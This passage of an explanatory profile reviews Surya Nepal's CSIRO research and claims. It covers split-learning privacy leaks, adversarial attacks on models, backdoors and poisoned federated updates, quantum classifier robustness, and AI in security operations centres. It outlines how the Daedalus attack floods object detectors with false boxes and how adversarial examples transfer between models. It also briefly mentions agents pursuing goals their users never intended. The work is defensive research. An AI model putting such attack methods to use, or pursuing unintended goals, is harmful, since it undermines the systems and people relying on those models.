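The team then measured data transfer, training time, energy use and memory use on Raspberry Pi 3s, which are small, cheap computers. Over 100 rounds of training on heartbeats, federated learning transferred about 29 MB per device. With five devices, split learning transferred 1,054 MB, because it has to send activations for every recording in every round. Split learning also took several times as long, because the devices took turns, and it used more energy but less memory.

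Larger models were impractical with either method. One round of federated learning took 8 hours 41 minutes for MobileNet, an image model with 3.2 million parameters. Split learning took about 2.5 hours because the server did most of the computation. Newer devices would be faster but would not reduce the data that split learning has to send.

### What split learning reveals

In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020), Abuadbba, Kim and six colleagues, with Nepal as last author, tested whether split learning keeps ECG recordings private. A 1D CNN is a network that slides small filters along a sequence, such as a heartbeat signal. The split model was 98.9% accurate, the same as the model before splitting.

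The privacy results were poor. The client's layers produced 16 channels of activations, and when the team plotted these, some looked much like the original heartbeat. The team measured the similarity with distance correlation, which is 0 for independent signals and 1 for fully dependent ones. The most revealing channel after two layers averaged 0.89 over 10,000 recordings. The server could therefore see much of the signal without a sophisticated attack, and ECG signals can identify individuals as well as reveal disease.

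Abuadbba and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to give the client eight convolutional layers instead of two, but this lowered the highest correlation only to 0.69. It also reduced accuracy and gave the client more computing to do, which split learning is supposed to avoid.

The other remedy was differential privacy, which adds random noise to the activations. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and lower values mean more noise. At ε = 1, the strongest setting tested, the noise protected every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%.

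The study covers one dataset and small networks, so the figures may not apply to deeper models. It does show that keeping raw data on a device is not enough to keep it private.

### Adversarial examples and object detectors

Nepal has also worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool models nobody has tampered with. Defences against them do not necessarily stop backdoors. A common defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. Gao and colleagues describe a study in which models trained this way were still vulnerable to backdoors, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that the training may increase the risk.

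A defender can also use a backdoor against adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues planted one in their own model as a trap. An attacker searching for a small change that fools the model tends to find the planted weakness first, and the defender can recognise the neuron activity it causes. Another team used backdoors to check whether a company had deleted users' data. Users add a private trigger to some of the data they contribute, and if the model still responds to the trigger after they ask for deletion, the company has probably not removed the data's influence.

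Nepal's best-known work on adversarial examples is *Daedalus* (2019), with Derui Wang and others, which attacks object detectors. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes around each object, then uses non-maximum suppression to keep the box with the highest confidence and discard others that overlap it too much. Daedalus alters the image so that the boxes shrink and no longer overlap enough for the detector to discard them, which fills the output with false detections.

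In the team's tests, up to 99.9% of detections were false, and mean average precision, the standard measure of a detector's accuracy, fell to zero. The attack also worked with printed posters. The team designed the altered images against several detectors at once, which let them attack a detector without knowing its parameters.

The tests used detectors from the late 2010s, such as YOLOv3. Some later detectors, starting with DETR in 2020, do not use non-maximum suppression, so this attack does not apply to them directly. They may still be vulnerable to other adversarial examples.

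## What Nepal has said about secure and trustworthy AI

In April 2023 CSIRO advised the Australian government on its cyber security strategy. The main authors, Nepal and CSIRO research director Liming Zhu, wrote on the agency's behalf, so the arguments are CSIRO's as much as theirs. *CSIRO Submission to 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper* (Zhu and Nepal, 2023) puts forward twelve ideas, several of which concern AI. It cites little evidence for most of them. Four of its five references support a single argument about standards. The fifth, a 2017 stock exchange report, is the source for the figure that only 7% of company directors understood the broader cyber security context in which their company operated.

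### Shared controls, testing and federated learning

Companies tend to give cyber security, privacy and AI risks to separate teams, each of which asks for its own funding and designs its own safeguards. Zhu and Nepal argue that many of these safeguards are similar or identical, so a company could build them once. Their main example is provenance technology, which keeps a trustworthy record linking data, code and models to the resulting predictions and decisions. A security team could use the record to find where tampering happened, and a privacy team could use it to find out whose data went into a model.

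Such a record would help against backdoors because the owner of a misbehaving model could trace the problem to a supplier or dataset. But knowing where data came from does not show that it is clean, just as a matching hash does not show that a model has no backdoor. Zhu and Nepal also expect shared controls to cut costs significantly, but give no estimate or source.

Zhu and Nepal write that many well-known standards are deliberately vague because technology changes faster than standards bodies can revise them. Companies have to work out what the wording requires, and even large ones make mistakes. As evidence, they cite BASESPEC, a 2021 study that compared the software that runs a phone's radio connection with the official cellular specification and found mismatches, some of them potential vulnerabilities. They also cite three papers on tools that find misused cryptography in software. They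 want Australia to follow NIST, which develops measurements and tests to go with its standards, and to give small firms cheap automated checks in place of consultants they cannot afford.

These studies support the view that a written standard is not enough, but none of them is about AI, where it is harder to know what to test. Engineers can compare phone software with a specification, but a neural network has no specification that lists the right output for every input. The usual test, accuracy on held-out data, misses backdoors.

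The claim about federated learning is the weakest of the three. Companies are often unwilling to share confidential information with regulators or security agencies. Zhu and Nepal suggest several ways around this, including trusted platforms for sharing data and secure enclaves, where software can analyse data that the analysts cannot see. They also write, without citing any source, that with federated learning and "distributed trust technologies", "collective trust can be achieved even with untrustworthy individual nodes and organisations".

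A bank that joined such a scheme would still have to trust the other banks not to send poisoned updates. The claim conflicts with Nepal's own research on this point, since the 2020 survey and his 2025 paper with Viet Vo both cover such attacks. Other technologies could confirm who sent an update, but not that the data behind it was genuine.

### The 2025 talk and quantum machine learning

In his 2025 talk at the security conference ACISP, Nepal divided his organisation's work on AI and security into three strands. The first uses AI for cyber defence, such as finding malware, phishing and vulnerable code or setting traps for attackers. The second is the security and safety of AI systems, and the third is reducing risk so that organisations can adopt AI. The last two strands include work on poisoning and backdoors, adversarial testing, deepfakes, AI agents and machine unlearning (removing the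 influence of particular data from a trained model). Nepal gives the overall aim as national productivity and competitiveness, so he presents security mainly as a way to get more use out of AI.

Nepal takes no position on loss of control or catastrophic AI risk in either the slides or the submission. CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026) discusses agents that pursue goals in ways their users never intended, but Zhu wrote it alone.

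One project in the talk is closely related to the misinformation theme that Nepal leads at the Responsible AI Research Centre. Shahroz Tariq and others designed a deepfake detector, DF-P2E, for journalists and investigators. It highlights the parts of an image that led to its verdict, describes them in a caption and expands the caption into an explanation, so that users can question the result.

Nepal's boldest claim in the talk is that quantum machine learning is "highly resilient against adversarial and cyber attacks". He argues that current defences rely on training models better, which does not guarantee trust. CSIRO has a project worth over A$4 million with the Australian Army and ASCA, a defence innovation agency, to develop what he calls a "Quantum Shield" for AI.

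He is right about training, since no known method makes an ordinary neural network reliably safe from adversarial examples. Whether quantum models are resilient depends on which model the attacker targeted. *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022) compared quantum models with ordinary neural networks on four sets of images. Nepal was not an author, but Muhammad Usman, the last author, had a post at Data61.

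Their quantum classifier stores an image in the state of a few qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ components, so 10 qubits have 1,024, enough to hold the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The state then passes through 200 layers of adjustable operations, and a measurement at the end gives the label. Training tunes the operations, much as it tunes the weights of an ordinary network. The team simulated the quantum classifiers instead of running them on quantum hardware.

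West and colleagues computed adversarial examples against an ordinary network. These also fooled a second ordinary network with a different design, but the quantum classifier kept reasonable accuracy even when the changes to the images were very large. They then computed adversarial examples against the quantum classifier itself. Its accuracy fell rapidly, and the same images also fooled the two ordinary networks and a quantum classifier with 500 layers.

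The quantum classifier had therefore resisted only attacks designed for a different kind of model. West and colleagues think the two kinds learn different features. The changes that fool the quantum classifier often make sense to a person, such as adding sleeves to a T-shirt or filling the gap between trouser legs, whereas those that fool an ordinary network do not. The team suggests running both side by side to detect attacks. This should catch those designed for ordinary networks but may miss those designed for quantum ones, which fool both.

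Keeping the quantum model secret would not solve the problem, because an attacker could train his own quantum classifier, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the secret model. Such examples carried over from the 200-layer classifier to the 500-layer one, though less strongly than between ordinary networks. At this size, the attacker could simulate his classifier without a quantum computer.

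Work on real quantum processors does not support the broad claim either. According to *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025), quantum models, like ordinary ones, are "intrinsically vulnerable" to adversarial attacks, and hardware noise can obscure how well an attack works. In *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan and Ying (2026) start from the same vulnerability and calculate a lower bound on how far an input must change before the model's answer can change. Such a bound is closer to the guarantee Nepal wants, but quantum computing does not provide it automatically, and it has to be calculated for each model.

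West and colleagues tested adversarial examples, not backdoors. A quantum classifier is also trained to fit labels, so false labels would presumably cause it to make errors too.

### People and AI in security operations centres

In the 2023 submission, Zhu and Nepal wrote that AI alone cannot block attacks at scale and that teaming people with AI might be the right approach. Nepal has worked on this with Tariq, Mohan Baruwal Chhetri, Cécile Paris and others at CSIRO. They study security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts check alerts from automated monitoring systems. Many of the alerts are false, and false alarms from a detector like STRIP would add to them. Analysts who see too many alerts start to miss real threats, a problem known as alert fatigue. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that businesses face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave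 nearly half uninvestigated.

In a 2025 survey, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris reviewed research and commercial products for reducing alert fatigue. According to CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, the survey covers the causes of alert fatigue and the limits of three responses: automating decisions, using AI to support analysts' decisions, and having analysts and AI work together.

The same four researchers designed A2C to combine all three. In *A2C*, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) describe how the system would handle suspicious network activity. A model called the rejector scores how closely the activity resembles the AI's training data. If the score is above a threshold, a classifier identifies the threat and responds automatically. Otherwise the case goes to a human expert, along with the reason for the rejection and the classifier's best guesses. If the expert still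 cannot decide, they investigate further with an AI assistant.

The team tested the design by simulation. They divided each dataset into classes that the AI knew, classes that only the expert knew and classes that neither knew. With MNIST, for example, the AI knew the even digits, the expert also knew 1, 3 and 5, and neither knew 7 or 9. These are the F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, with the most capable simulated expert:

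| Data | AI alone | AI defers to expert | Exploration solves half of the remaining cases | Exploration solves all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 48.99% | 77.42% | 86.26% | 95.10% |
| FMNIST clothing | 43.93% | 70.76% | 78.96% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 37.38% | 64.75% | 72.99% | 81.24% |
| KDDCup99 network intrusions | 33.43% | 35.18% | 65.71% | 96.24% |

Tariq and colleagues highlight the rise from 33.43% to 96.24% on network intrusions. But they assumed the share of cases that joint exploration would solve instead of measuring it, so the last two columns show only how much exploration would help if it worked. The low scores for AI alone also come from the set-up. On CIFAR10, the classifier scored 74.76% on the five classes it knew and exactly half that on all ten.

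In a second experiment, copies of GPT-4 played both the analysts and the assistant. Each pair discussed one example of each of seven unfamiliar kinds of intrusion, earning a point for a correct answer and half a point for advising caution. The best pairs got five right and advised caution on two, scoring 85.7%. Because all seven examples were intrusions, a pair that called everything an intrusion would have scored 100%.

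Neither experiment involved human analysts. In his 2025 slides, Nepal credits A2C with improved accuracy and "user satisfaction", but these simulations cannot measure user satisfaction. He may have been referring to later tests, since CSIRO mentions "real-world cybersecurity studies" in its summary of the 2025 journal version.

The team's study of real analysts, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), is more informative. It examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Nepal is one of its seven authors, and CSIRO lists the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The analysts volunteered and could use the model for any work, as long as they gave it no confidential data. Three researchers sorted the questions by wording, subject and purpose, after checking that they agreed on samples.

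About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a particular command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing or editing, and 11% were about code. Conversations were short, and three-quarters of the multi-step ones had only two or three questions. Use grew from fewer than 10 questions a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. However, 34 of the 45 analysts remained light users, while one sent about 600 questions. Excluding that analyst did not change which tasks were most common.

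Only about 4% of the questions eSentire's analysts asked GPT-4 were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves, so they recommend building tools that show evidence first. Studies reviewed in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also found that practitioners see AI as an aid rather than something that acts alone. But the analysts may have asked for few verdicts because GPT-4 often lacked the information to give one. It had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and analysts could not show it confidential data. They might ask for more verdicts from a model with access to the whole case.

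The study does not show whether GPT-4 made the analysts better at their jobs, because the team had no measures of speed or accuracy. In CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), Baruwal Chhetri said that this way of working "builds trust, and frees up time for higher-value tasks", but the team did not measure trust or time saved.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, gives more direct evidence for keeping people involved. In the study, summaries that a language model wrote on its own often left out critical details or introduced errors. Working with the model reduced the analysts' effort and made the summaries more readable and consistent.

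CSIRO plans to follow up the eSentire study by using two years of data and asking analysts about their experiences. The follow-up will still be about GPT-4, which newer systems have long since overtaken.
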